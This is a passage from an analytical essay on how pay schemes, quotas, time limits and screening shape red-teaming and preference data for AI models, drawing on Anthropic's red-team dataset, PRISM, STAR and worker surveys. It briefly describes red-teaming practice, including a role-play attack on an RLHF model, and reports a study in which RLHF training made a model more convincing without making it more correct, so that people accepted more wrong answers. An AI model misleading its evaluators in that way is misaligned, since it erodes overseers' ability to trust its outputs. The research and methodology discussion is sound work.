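One explanation is that workers ran out of ideas. Someone writing her six-hundredth attack has probably used her best ideas already, however she is paid. This is hard to separate from the effect of pay, because both explanations predict that the busiest workers use the most templates. Workers who run out of ideas fall back on templates, but templates also let workers finish more sets. A better test is to compare the hourly workers from Upwork with equally busy Mechanical Turk workers. If both groups used templates equally often, pay by the set would be a poor explanation. Outsiders can check this because Anthropic released an anonymous worker number and a platform label with each attack. But only 17 workers came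 from Upwork, so the habits of one or two could decide the result.

The other explanation is that a template can be a sensible way to test a model. A researcher who wants to know whether a model insults some groups more readily than others would keep the wording fixed and change only the group, so forty attacks on forty groups make a reasonable experiment. Changing the first letter of the insult 26 times for each group is harder to defend, since the letter has little to do with how the model treats anyone. Even a well-planned series can distort a success rate calculated from the published data if nobody marks it as a series. The 26 letters would count as 26 separate attacks, although they are close to being one attack repeated.

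Near-duplicates also appear in data that wasn't produced by workers completing paid sets. AdvBench is a widely reused list of about 500 harmful requests that its makers generated with a language model. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that many of its prompts differed only superficially. Other interviewees warned that a dataset can seem diverse even when many of its prompts differ by only a few words.

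Pay is still the most natural explanation for the alphabet of insults, because that template saves a lot of effort and achieves little else. But the lack of a cap on sets may have mattered as much as the pay. An average member of the busy group supplied 1.6 percent of the dataset, so one person's habit could noticeably affect it, whatever caused the habit.

### Paying for successful attacks

Anthropic paid its workers the same whether or not their attacks succeeded, and the workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. A developer could instead pay only for successful attacks, so that workers would earn nothing from a template that didn't work.

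*IH-Challenge* (2026), a project on training models to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, combined base pay with bounties for successful attacks. Each of 127 remote workers attacked ten assigned combinations of a model and a type of task. The researchers added $30 to a combination's bounty for each worker assigned to it. Most combinations had 17 workers and therefore a bounty of $510.

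Workers averaged 33 attempts per task against the original model and succeeded on 36 percent of tasks. Against a hardened version, they averaged 52 attempts and succeeded on 12 percent. Workers paid by the set would have had no financial reason to make the extra attempts. But every worker was offered the bounty, so this comparison of two models can't show how much of the persistence came from the money.

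Bounties also require someone to decide which attacks succeeded, and people often disagree. Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 attacks at random, half of them on a model trained with RLHF, and had three reviewers rate the success of each on a five-point scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. If attackers and reviewers often disagree about whether an attack worked, a bounty will produce many disputes.

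Automatic judges would be cheaper, but their verdicts also differ. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight of them on the same 1,040 model replies. The share counted as successful attacks ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 percent, depending on the judge and the model under attack. The verdicts were split on 112 replies, including 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had counted as successes. The unanimous verdicts were mostly on failures, so a bounty would depend heavily on the choice of judge.

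The same researchers reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an attack success rate but only 11 evaluated the diversity of the attacks. A hundred copies of one working attack would raise the success rate, and most of these papers reported nothing that would reveal the copying.

### What Anthropic's reanalysis can and can't correct

The Anthropic study was mainly meant to compare four types of model, each in three sizes. Models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. The system that was hardest to attack wrote 16 replies and showed the worker only the two least harmful.

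Since a few workers had produced most of the attacks, an unusually skilled or careless one could have distorted these comparisons. Ganguli and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model in which, roughly,

result of an attack = worker's baseline + harmfulness of the plan + platform + type and size of the AI model + error.

The analysis gives each worker a separate baseline, so that someone whose attacks usually succeed doesn't make the models she faced look weak. It also adjusts for how harmful her plan was, using an automatic score of the description she wrote beforehand. The main results held after these adjustments. The researchers had also assigned workers to models at random, which is further reason to trust the comparison.

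But a baseline only captures how well a worker does overall. If a template works on plain models but fails on those trained with RLHF, heavy use of it would widen the measured gap between the two types, and adjusting for each worker's baseline wouldn't remove the effect. Adjustments also can't supply attacks that nobody tried. When Anthropic's staff attacked the models informally, they succeeded by asking the RLHF model to play a malevolent character. They report that this kind of attack was missing from the released dataset.

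The reanalysis also examined the results of attacks, whereas Anthropic trained the reward model on workers' choices between replies. Those training pairs came from attacks on a single model, which accounted for 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks. So the training pairs could still contain artifacts even though the model comparisons held up.

Before the project, trust and safety professionals advised Ganguli and colleagues to pay for time and avoid quotas, because strict quotas add to the stress of reading disturbing material. The researchers followed this advice for the reviewers, who were all from Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour. The researchers say the platforms' features determined where they could apply it, and the Mechanical Turk attackers were still paid by the set. The advice was about workers' well-being, but following it for everyone would also have removed the financial reward for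 template attacks.

### PRISM's two-turn minimum

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) expected a minimum number of turns to affect their data and tried to prevent this. They recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They asked each person for six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to the person's values, and two about something controversial.

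Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. The researchers required at least two turns per conversation, including the opening one, and asked participants to vary the length between two and ten turns to avoid creating an artifact.

The request only partly worked. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and the number of conversations fell sharply after the second turn. Kirk and colleagues report in an appendix that most conversations had exactly two turns. The average and standard deviation imply that this share can't have been much above 58 percent. With a larger share at two turns, an average of 3.4 would require a wider spread.

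Conversation lengths can peak at the minimum even when nobody is trying to do as little as possible. Suppose people ignore the rule, and a conversation has the same chance of ending after each turn from the second onward. For conversations to average 3.4 turns, that chance must be about 42 percent, so 42 percent end at two turns, 24 percent at three and 14 percent at four. Two turns is therefore the most common length. If "most" means more than half, PRISM has at least eight percentage points more two-turn conversations than this model predicts. That looks like bunching, but real conversations needn't follow the model, and the excess is much smaller than the peak.

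Only 74 participants stopped at two turns in every conversation. Even if each of them completed all six conversations, they would account for only 444, under 6 percent of the total. Most of the two-turn conversations therefore came from people who sometimes went on longer, and dropping everyone who always did the minimum would hardly change the peak. Some of the 74 may have stopped at two turns each time by chance rather than by strategy. If every conversation had an even chance of stopping at two turns, about 23 of 1,500 people would stop there in all six, and the share would be higher among people who held fewer conversations.

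Money may have played some part. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and the task took 70 minutes on average. But their listed costs come to £9.90 per participant in every country, which suggests a flat sum based on the expected time. Anyone who finished in 45 minutes would then have earned £13.20 an hour, so the flat sum would have rewarded speed as a piece rate does.

Boredom may also explain the short conversations, since participants rated answers at every turn and filled in a page of feedback after each conversation. It would be a more likely cause if conversations got shorter from the first to the sixth than if they were equally short throughout.

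Many conversations may also have reached a natural end. A person who asks a factual question and gets a good answer has little more to say, and the researchers had instructed the models to keep answers to about 50 words. Later turns also gave participants less to judge, because both answers now came from the same model and resembled each other more. Kirk and colleagues found that scores rose and moved closer together after the first turn. The minimum therefore forced people to add a turn in which the choice was usually harder and less meaningful. A developer who mainly wants clear preferences might do better to use that time for another opening message.

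### Quotas by type of conversation

Some participants deviated from PRISM's other quota, two conversations of each type, because they misunderstood the instructions, had technical problems or lost count. The screen showed how many conversations they had completed in total but not how many of each type.

To correct for this, Kirk and colleagues marked a balanced subset. They kept people with at least one conversation of each type, then took either three or six conversations per person, with equal numbers of each type. This left 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people and excluded about one conversation in six. A separate counter for each type would have been an easy way to keep some of the excluded conversations in the subset.

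The quota did achieve its main purpose. The type of conversation people chose had a significant effect on the topics they raised, so asking for conversations about values and controversy brought in subjects that open-ended chats would have covered less. Asking for six conversations also roughly capped how many each person contributed. PRISM participants averaged about five, and the design did not allow anyone to supply 600.

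### Assigning the attack

A developer can also tell red-teamers what to attack. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind did this with 225 red-teamers, who produced 8,360 conversations. For each conversation, a program filled in a standard set of instructions with a safety rule to break, a level of aggressiveness, and a kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also assigned a demographic group. Red-teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting.

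Weidinger and colleagues encouraged red-teamers to take 10 to 15 turns per conversation but let them decide when to stop. They paid for time spent so that there was "no incentive to rush". Conversations averaged 16.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 11.3, and, judging by the total hours, took about 12 minutes each. Anthropic's workers could finish a conversation in six minutes or less.

| Collection | Rule on length | Pay | Length in practice |
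|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Four turns requested, not enforced | By the set of five, or hourly for a few | Mostly one to four turns |
| Kirk and colleagues | At least two, with a request to vary up to ten | £9 an hour, apparently as a flat sum | Average of 3.4 turns |
| Weidinger and colleagues | 10 to 15 encouraged | For time spent | Average of 16.4 turns |

These projects differed in their tasks, models and participants as well as their pay, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one rule. They may also have counted turns differently. If the STAR figure counts the person's messages and the model's replies separately, its average is about eight exchanges, still far more than in the other two. Hourly pay also affects length, so an average above the suggested range could mean that people were absorbed in the task or that they saw no reason to finish.

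Assigning attacks changed which topics the data covered. Weidinger and colleagues took nearly 4,000 conversations from STAR, a similar number from Anthropic's data, and others from a public red-teaming contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, and used software to sort them into 20 clusters by meaning. The three largest clusters held 56 percent of the STAR conversations, 52 percent of Anthropic's and 43 percent of the contest's. By this measure, STAR was no more varied than the others. But its largest clusters were about gender and race bias, racism, and medicine, which its instructions targeted. The largest clusters in Anthropic's data were requests for help with malicious acts, sexually explicit or other creative writing, and crime, topics that workers had largely chosen themselves.

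The contest data also suggest that attacks concentrate on favorite themes even when participants aren't paid by the set. However, grouping attacks by meaning is an imprecise way to study templates, because twenty rewordings of one attack and twenty different attacks on the same theme can end up in the same cluster.

Assigned attacks resemble the systematic use of templates described earlier, except that the developer chooses what varies and records it. Because the program drew the groups at random, Weidinger and colleagues could test whether the model treated combinations of race and gender differently from what race or gender alone would predict, and they found that it did. A worker could still reuse one opening line for every group she was assigned, but she couldn't choose the easiest group and rule every time.

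The drawbacks are a heavier mental load and less freedom. Weidinger and colleagues used at most five instructions at once and suspect that experts would find even those restrictive. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that a fixed list of harms can also miss unexpected ones. One of their interviewees set 22 categories in advance, while another sorted real users' attacks into six types afterward. Sorting afterward can reveal surprises but depends more on the researcher's judgment.

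Two earlier projects, Meta's Bot Adversarial Dialogue and Google's LaMDA, also had crowdworkers provoke a chatbot in open-ended conversation. Meta's instructions defined categories of harm, whereas Anthropic left "harmful" undefined. Ganguli and colleagues thought their attacks were more varied than those in Meta's dataset of roughly 5,000 conversations. They hadn't measured this, and they attributed the difference partly to having collected more attacks.

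Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested such differences by giving an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions, including Anthropic's and Meta's. Across 22,500 attacks, both vague and very specific descriptions of the harm did better than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions with explicit definitions were associated with fewer. All 45 versions came from five originals that differed in several ways at once, so it is hard to attribute the results to any single feature. The most important limitation here is that an AI attacker isn't paid and doesn't get tired, so the experiment can't show how a worker paid $8.50 a set would respond to the same instructions.

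### Choosing a rule

For red-teaming, the evidence supports capping each person's contribution more clearly than it supports any particular minimum. A cap limits how much one person's habits can distort the data, whether or not those habits result from pay. It also raises recruitment and training costs and restricts how much the most talented attackers can contribute. Ganguli and colleagues found that some workers were much more effective than others, so a developer might raise the cap for people whose attacks are successful and varied.

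A turn minimum makes most sense when the developer needs to study what happens late in a conversation. Otherwise, the developer can ask for a range of turns, pay for time and let annotators stop when they want, preferably with a button to record why. Reasons such as "The model refused twice" and "I got what I wanted" are useful data, and annotators who can give them have less need to add filler. Filler is harder to detect afterward than bunching at the minimum, because a dull third message may be sincere.

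If a developer needs conversations of many lengths, it could assign the length at random, as STAR assigned its targets. One conversation might be assigned two turns and the next seven. None of the three projects tried this. Random lengths would keep conversations from clustering at a single number of turns and would break the link between a conversation's length and the person or topic behind it. But they would also force more padding on people whose conversations had reached a natural end. The developer could estimate the effect of this by comparing the third turn of conversations assigned three turns with the third turn of those assigned seven. If people choose more carelessly when they know they have four more turns to get through, the long assignments do more harm than good.

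## Setting the pace: time limits, daily targets and AI-written answers

Many annotators also work under time pressure. A vendor can close a task after a fixed time, publish an expected time for each task, ask for a certain number of tasks per day, or score annotators on their speed. These rules can make even annotators who are paid by the hour rush.

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes starting this work after a government career in which he told his staff to double-check everything. His new tasks included matching images, reviewing AI output and writing prompts. The software timed him, calculated his performance from those times, and gave a task to someone else if he took too long. He considers himself quick with a computer but writes that he had to rush.

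### Expected times and expiring tasks

Of the 160 US data workers whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed between April and July 2025, 69 percent had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks. More than half of that group said the time was often too short to do a task accurately. One woman who checked facts all day had five minutes for each task, which comes to 96 tasks in eight hours. Only 14 percent of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, so many probably didn't know how fast they had to work.

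Using the average time as a limit is harsh because, when tasks vary in length, many will take longer than average even for someone working at a normal speed. The limit can also tighten even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose a vendor starts at five minutes, every annotator aims to finish ten percent early to be safe, and the vendor then recalculates the average from their times. After three such updates, the limit is about three minutes and 39 seconds. The survey doesn't establish how vendors calculate their figures, but one worker described a worry about being average that would push annotators to finish early in this way.

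Raters can lose pay when they exceed a task's time limit. A rater at the vendor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that he had five minutes to review a video that might last three hours, and that if he took ten minutes, he was paid for five. Other Telus workers reported wages of $14 an hour. At that rate, he would earn $1.17 for ten minutes' work, or $7 an hour. The cap turns an hourly wage into a piece rate for every task that takes longer than the limit.

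On some projects at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing. A former worker there described red-teaming tasks in which she had two hours to make the model misbehave and earned nothing if she failed. If such a task paid $30, an annotator who had spent 110 minutes without success would have ten minutes left to earn it. She would have a strong incentive to reuse an attack that worked last week, or to report a mildly rude reply as a serious failure. The former worker didn't say that she did either, but both would be hard to see in the finished data.

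The most common response to a short time limit may be to avoid the task. More than 60 percent of respondents skipped tasks or passed them to someone else at least occasionally because the time was too short, and 33 percent did so every week. The effect on the data depends on who ends up labeling those tasks. A specialist with more time may give a task a better label. But if the task only goes to others with the same five-minute limit, it will probably end up with whoever is most willing to guess.

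Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay for that time. An annotator gains little by finishing early when no other task is available, so the timer may then be the main reason she rushes.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented. Many respondents rated search results or moderated content instead of comparing chatbot answers. Their accounts are good evidence that the rules exist and that people skip, hurry and worry because of them, but they can't show how many labels are wrong, because nobody had the same work redone at a slower pace.

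### A disputed daily target

Even the size of a target can be hard to establish. The best-known dispute is several years old and concerns labels for a toxicity filter rather than preference pairs. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, investigated a project that OpenAI outsourced to Sama in late 2021. Three workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000.

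| Passages per shift | Time for each | Longest average passage a worker could read in full |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7 min 43 s | 1,851 words |
| 150 (workers, low end) | 3 min 36 s | 864 words |
| 250 (workers, high end) | 2 min 10 s | 518 words |

The last column assumes that a worker reads 240 words a minute for nine hours without a break and takes no time to choose a label. By Sama's figure, workers could have read nearly any mixture of passages carefully, but by the workers' highest figure, they could have done so only if most passages were short.

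Sama's workers could also earn commission for accuracy and speed. Perrigo calculated that a junior labeler earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax and up to $1.44, or nine percent more, for exceeding every target. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74. If Perrigo's figures are right, the bonus was a weak incentive compared with the fear of losing the job.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama managed the workers' pay. Even if that is true, a client can influence the pace without setting a target. OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour, or $112.50 for a nine-hour shift. Each labeled passage would therefore cost OpenAI $1.61 at 70 passages a shift and 45 cents at 250. Silva, writing for the research organization SOMO, concludes that large technology companies influence conditions at their suppliers through price pressure and tight deadlines. One worker in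 the US survey recalled a meeting at which the head of Google's rating projects said workers would lose their jobs unless they completed tasks faster.

### What a limit leaves time for

Reading speed gives a rough check on any time limit. Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?*, combined 190 studies and put the average for adults reading English nonfiction silently at 238 words a minute. At that speed, an annotator needs about 113 seconds to read a preference pair with a 50-word prompt and two 200-word responses. Deciding which response is better takes additional time.

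| Length of each response | Reading time | Left from a three-minute limit | Left from a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 1 min 53 s | 1 min 7 s | 3 min 7 s |
| 400 words | 3 min 33 s | None (33 s over) | 1 min 27 s |
| 600 words | 5 min 13 s | None (2 min 13 s over) | None (13 s over) |

Real projects have used both limits. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* cites a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. For some of those tasks, they also had to compare an answer with its sources. The former Outlier worker described a five-minute average on tasks that involved reading an essay-length text, assigning a grade and writing feedback.

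Writing feedback takes up much of the time. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that contractors improving ChatGPT for OpenAI read a real user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of responses. If someone composes a considered comment at 30 words a minute, which is a guess, an 80-word critique takes two minutes and 40 seconds. With a five-minute limit and two 200-word responses to read, that person would have 27 seconds left for the summary and the decision.

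Annotators can take less time than this if they skim, or if they reject a response after one line because it answers the wrong question. But an annotator who skims a long response can easily miss a false claim in the last paragraph while still noticing the response's length, headings and confident opening. Hurried annotators who rely on those features will share a bias that more labels can't correct.

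Reading speed also varies widely around the average. Brysbaert estimates that most adults read nonfiction at 175 to 300 words a minute. At those speeds, the 450-word pair takes between 90 seconds and two minutes 34 seconds to read, so a tight time limit partly selects for fast readers. Raters working in a second language are likely to need even longer.

### Experiments on time pressure

The few experiments on time limits found better results than workers' accounts would suggest. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic, with various time limits or none, and compared their answers with editors' judgments of the same documents. Time limits improved the workers' judgments, which were best at 25 to 30 seconds per document. The limits may have kept workers focused, or extra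 time may not have helped because readers can often tell what a document is about from its first few lines.

Krishna, Hata and colleagues went much further in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing* (2016). They showed workers a rapid stream of items, with images on screen for only a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key for each match. Workers inevitably pressed late or missed items. But each worker saw the items in a different random order, so the mistakes fell on different items, and a statistical model of reaction times could identify which item each key press referred to. The method was often about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting. It also worked for some short text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a message.

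That method depends on errors that differ from worker to worker, so it wouldn't correct a shared preference for longer responses. Both experiments also used tasks that workers could mostly judge at a glance, unlike checking a 600-word answer about tax law.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) suggests that a few minutes is often too little to catch a persuasive mistake. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The questions concerned either a long reading passage or a programming problem. Training with RLHF made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks, and people's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 percent on the reading questions and 18.3 percent on the programming problems. The study didn't compare different time limits, so it can't show whether another ten minutes would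 have helped.

A developer could answer this question for its own data fairly cheaply by randomly assigning limits of three minutes, ten minutes or none to the same set of preference pairs, then checking how often each group chose the longer response. Detecting a change from 50 to 55 percent takes roughly 1,600 labels per group, or more if a few annotators supply most of them. At $15 an hour, the median wage in the US survey, 1,600 labels at ten minutes each cost $4,000 in wages.

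Time limits also have practical benefits. At $15 an hour, 100,000 comparisons cost $125,000 if each takes five minutes and $250,000 if each takes ten. Without a limit, an hourly worker can leave a task open during lunch, and an abandoned task may never return to the queue. A developer can prevent both with a generous cutoff that has little effect on honest work. It can also base the expected time on the number of words, pay for reasonable overruns, and let annotators report that they ran out of time instead of forcing them to choose.

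### Having a chatbot do the task

An annotator who can't read 1,250 words in five minutes can paste them into a chatbot and get a choice and a critique within seconds. Crowdworkers were quick to start using chatbots for their tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Mechanical Turk to shorten summaries of medical research. They combined a text classifier with records of keystrokes and pasting, and estimated that between 33 and 46 percent of workers had used a language model. The range is wide because they collected fewer than 50 summaries. Workers may use chatbots less on other tasks, since shortening a difficult text is an especially tempting one to hand over.

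Later estimates are similar. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues on the same kind of task, estimated language model use at about 30 percent when workers were given no instructions about it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked participants from an online research platform whether they had ever used a language model to answer open-ended survey questions, and 34 percent said they had. The share of answers written by a model could be much lower, because that figure includes people who had done so only once. But some people who had used one may not have admitted it.

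No comparable estimate appears to exist for the contractors who now produce much of the feedback data. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that vendors have dismissed multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for using AI. One contractor said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught." Another shared what looked like a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. These accounts show that contractors still use AI despite a ban. They can't be used to calculate a rate, because some projects have more than ten thousand people and nobody knows how many contractors escaped notice.

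They also don't show that time pressure was the cause. The dismissed contractor told Cox about needing "a little boost" and feeling no joy in the work, which sounds more like boredom than time pressure. Someone paid per task would have the same temptation without a time limit. The experiments on crowdworkers didn't vary the deadline either, so the link between short limits and chatbot use remains a reasonable guess.

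Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detecting misuse and removes people immediately once it confirms a case.

The damage depends on which part of the task the chatbot does. If an annotator reads both responses, makes up her own mind and has a chatbot polish the critique, the preference label is still hers. If the chatbot chooses, the developer pays human rates for a machine's judgment, and the reward model will learn that machine's biases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested for one such bias, a preference for longer answers, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023) by padding answers with reworded versions of points they already contained. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model favored the padded answers 91 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-4. Those models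 are out of date, and newer ones may make better judges than a tired person with two minutes left, which would help with questions of fact but wouldn't tell the developer what people prefer.

Chatbot labels can also make a dataset look better than it is. If 60 percent of people prefer response A, two careful annotators will agree on that pair only 52 percent of the time, while two who ask the same chatbot will agree almost every time. A vendor that scores annotators by their agreement with one another may therefore reward the chatbot users it intends to dismiss.

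Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sabotaged the ratings, either choosing at random or picking the worst output on purpose. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. That is probably right for a lone saboteur, but deliberately reversing labels does twice as much harm as choosing at random. If every careful annotator would choose A over B, A's share of the labels falls to 95 percent when a tenth of them are random and to 90 percent when a tenth are reversed.

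### Detecting AI-written answers

An internal document that Cox obtained tells the people who review OpenAI contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable." Reviewers should instead judge the overall pattern, looking for signs such as repetitive words, heavy use of dashes and very fast completion. The document also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the contractor, who could then hide the signs better.

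That distrust of early detectors was justified. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human text, and withdrew it six months later. If a vendor had run it on 1,000 critiques, 100 of them written by chatbots, it would have flagged 26 of those and 81 of the 900 honest ones, so about three in four flagged critiques would have been honest. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61 percent of essays by people taking an English proficiency test. Vendors recruit worldwide, so many honest annotators could lose their jobs because of such errors.

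Newer detectors are much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested several and found that one commercial detector, Pangram, rarely missed AI text or flagged human text, even in very short passages. The document's blanket warning therefore looks too pessimistic, although a detector that did well on one set of texts may do worse on text from newer chatbots. If a detector caught 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flagged one percent of human text, it would flag 90 chatbot critiques and nine honest ones in the example above. That would be accurate enough for selecting work to review more closely, but not for automatic dismissal.

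Experienced readers can also be good at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had people who often use ChatGPT for writing judge 300 articles, and the majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one. That supports relying on human reviewers, as long as vendors choose people with that experience and ask more than one. However, reviewers of feedback data have a harder job, because a two-sentence comment contains far fewer clues than a whole article.

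Very fast completion is an unreliable sign of cheating when a vendor also demands speed. Honest annotators who work hard to beat the expected time can look like cheats, and cheats can avoid suspicion by waiting before they submit. Monitoring software, which Salomons had to install, might record someone pasting from a chatbot on the same computer, but not someone copying an answer from a phone.

Text detection can't help when the annotator submits only a click. A developer could require a written reason for each choice, giving reviewers something to examine, but writing it would take up more of the time limit and give annotators another reason to use a chatbot. Prevention has had some success. In their follow-up study, Veselovsky and colleagues roughly halved the use of language models by asking workers not to use them and making them harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste.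 The workers they asked to write unaided produced summaries with fewer of the essential keywords, so a developer that enforces a ban should expect rougher text and allow more time for it.

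## Deciding who may work: entry tests, approval records and gold questions

Pay and deadlines push every annotator to cut corners, but some resist more than others, so developers try to hire careful people and catch the careless ones. On an open platform, they usually check an annotator's record with earlier employers first, then give her an entry test, then a trial batch of paid work, and then hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. The evidence on platform records comes from general crowdwork, while the accounts of entry tests and two recent papers on monitoring deal directly with preference data.

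### Platform records

Employers on Mechanical Turk can filter workers by how many of their tasks have been approved and by their approval rate, the percentage of their submissions that were approved. Amazon also grants some workers "Master" status and charges employers extra to use them. Employers often combine filters. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), a study of crowdworkers for summarization tasks, required more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99 percent to take its entry test.

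A low approval rate is a warning sign of inattention. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) recounts an experiment in which 33.9 percent of workers with approval below 90 percent failed at least one attention check, compared with 2.6 percent of those above 95 percent. The difference by number of completed tasks was smaller, with 29 percent of the less productive workers and 16.7 percent of the more productive ones failing a check. The paper's own study looked at workers with Amazon's Masters qualification, approval of at least 98 percent and 1,000 or more approved tasks. The researchers expected no inattention in this group but found some, perhaps because people were multitasking.

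Master status may still be useful for chatbot work. *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023) reports that, among people paid to talk to chatbots and rate them, Masters wrote more fluently than other workers. The other workers often gave scores averaging 99 percent to chatbots that plainly repeated and contradicted themselves. These were impressions from collecting the data, not results of a controlled comparison.

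Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, compared 15 combinations of approval rate and number of completed tasks, with about 15 workers in each. One job was to mark every mention of two entities in a short document, and the other was to rate the sentiment of ten examples. Workers with approval below 99 percent did worse at both, however many tasks they had completed. Above 99 percent, more experienced workers were better at marking mentions. On sentiment, the least and most experienced groups both did better than those in between. With so few people per group, the sentiment pattern could be chance, but it gives little support to requiring a high task count for every job.

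An approval rate records whether employers accepted the work, and they rarely have grounds to reject a careless preference label. The rate also gives workers good reason to avoid difficult or subjective tasks, because a worker with 100 submissions falls below 99 percent at her second rejection. Mechanical Turk lets workers look at a task and return it without penalty. In Kummerfeld's first job, 657 people did this and only 216 finished. This may explain part of the experienced workers' advantage, since those who expected to do badly could leave.

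### Working to reach the required count

Kummerfeld found that employers' guides and workers' forums commonly recommend requiring at least 5,000 approved tasks. A pinned forum post advises newcomers to put approvals ahead of money for their first 1,000 tasks, because most of the better-paying employers won't accept them before then. Workers on Reddit reported taking from a month to a year to reach 5,000, with a median of 2.25 months.

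Kummerfeld describes this as full-time effort in the summary, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week. The total is about 195 hours, or five weeks at 40 hours a week. The figure also comes from only a handful of posts. Even so, the burden on the worker is considerable. Those 195 hours would bring in about $495 at $2.54 an hour, the median Mechanical Turk wage in an earlier study that Kummerfeld cites, compared with $1,414 at the US federal minimum wage.

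The requirement is a notch like the bonuses discussed earlier, except that the reward is access to better work. Someone with 4,000 approvals gains most by choosing short, safe tasks and finishing them fast. Reaching 5,000 approvals in 195 hours means completing a task every 140 seconds on average. A developer who wants people to think for ten minutes about two long answers would then be recruiting workers who have spent weeks practicing speed. Whether that habit carries over to better-paid work is an open question, and experienced workers may just be good at recognizing which jobs are worth their time.

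### What a ten-question test can do

An entry test lets a developer examine the relevant skill directly. Suppose a test has ten questions, 30 percent of applicants are careless, and careful applicants answer 85 percent of the questions correctly while careless ones answer 60 percent correctly. The binomial distribution gives each group's chance of getting at least the number right required to pass.

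| Pass mark | Careful applicants admitted | Careless applicants admitted | Careless share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 95% | 38% | 15% |
| 8 of 10 | 82% | 17% | 8% |
| 9 of 10 | 54% | 5% | 4% |

With a pass mark of eight, 574 careful annotators and 50 careless ones pass out of 1,000 applicants. The developer also turns away 126 careful people. This seems worthwhile, since the careless share falls from 30 percent to 8 percent and average accuracy rises from 77.5 to 83 percent.

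The calculation assumes that people work as they did on the test, but an applicant who knows she is being tested can concentrate for ten questions and relax once she has the job. If 24 percent of the careful people who passed later become careless, the workforce is back to 30 percent careless, the same share as among the applicants. The test is even less useful if the careless applicants are capable people who don't usually bother. If they all make an effort on the test, they pass as often as everyone else, and the developer has paid for a test that doesn't lower the share of careless workers. An entry test measures what people can do, but it reveals much less about how they will work when they are paid per task.

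Some tests exclude very few people. *MetaHarm* (2025), which presents a dataset of labeled YouTube videos, recruited Masters with approval rates above 95 percent and then asked them five screening questions, which 93.89 percent passed. Either the earlier filters had removed most unsuitable people, or the questions were too easy to screen them out.

Tests also take up applicants' time. Kummerfeld objects to screening questions because those who fail aren't paid for their work. He recommends giving almost anyone a short paid task, then inviting back those who do it well. This trial resembles the real job more closely than a test does, so it gives a better idea of how someone will work. However, the developer has to pay people it won't hire, and anyone who realizes that it is a trial can still work more carefully than usual.

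### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta chose annotators

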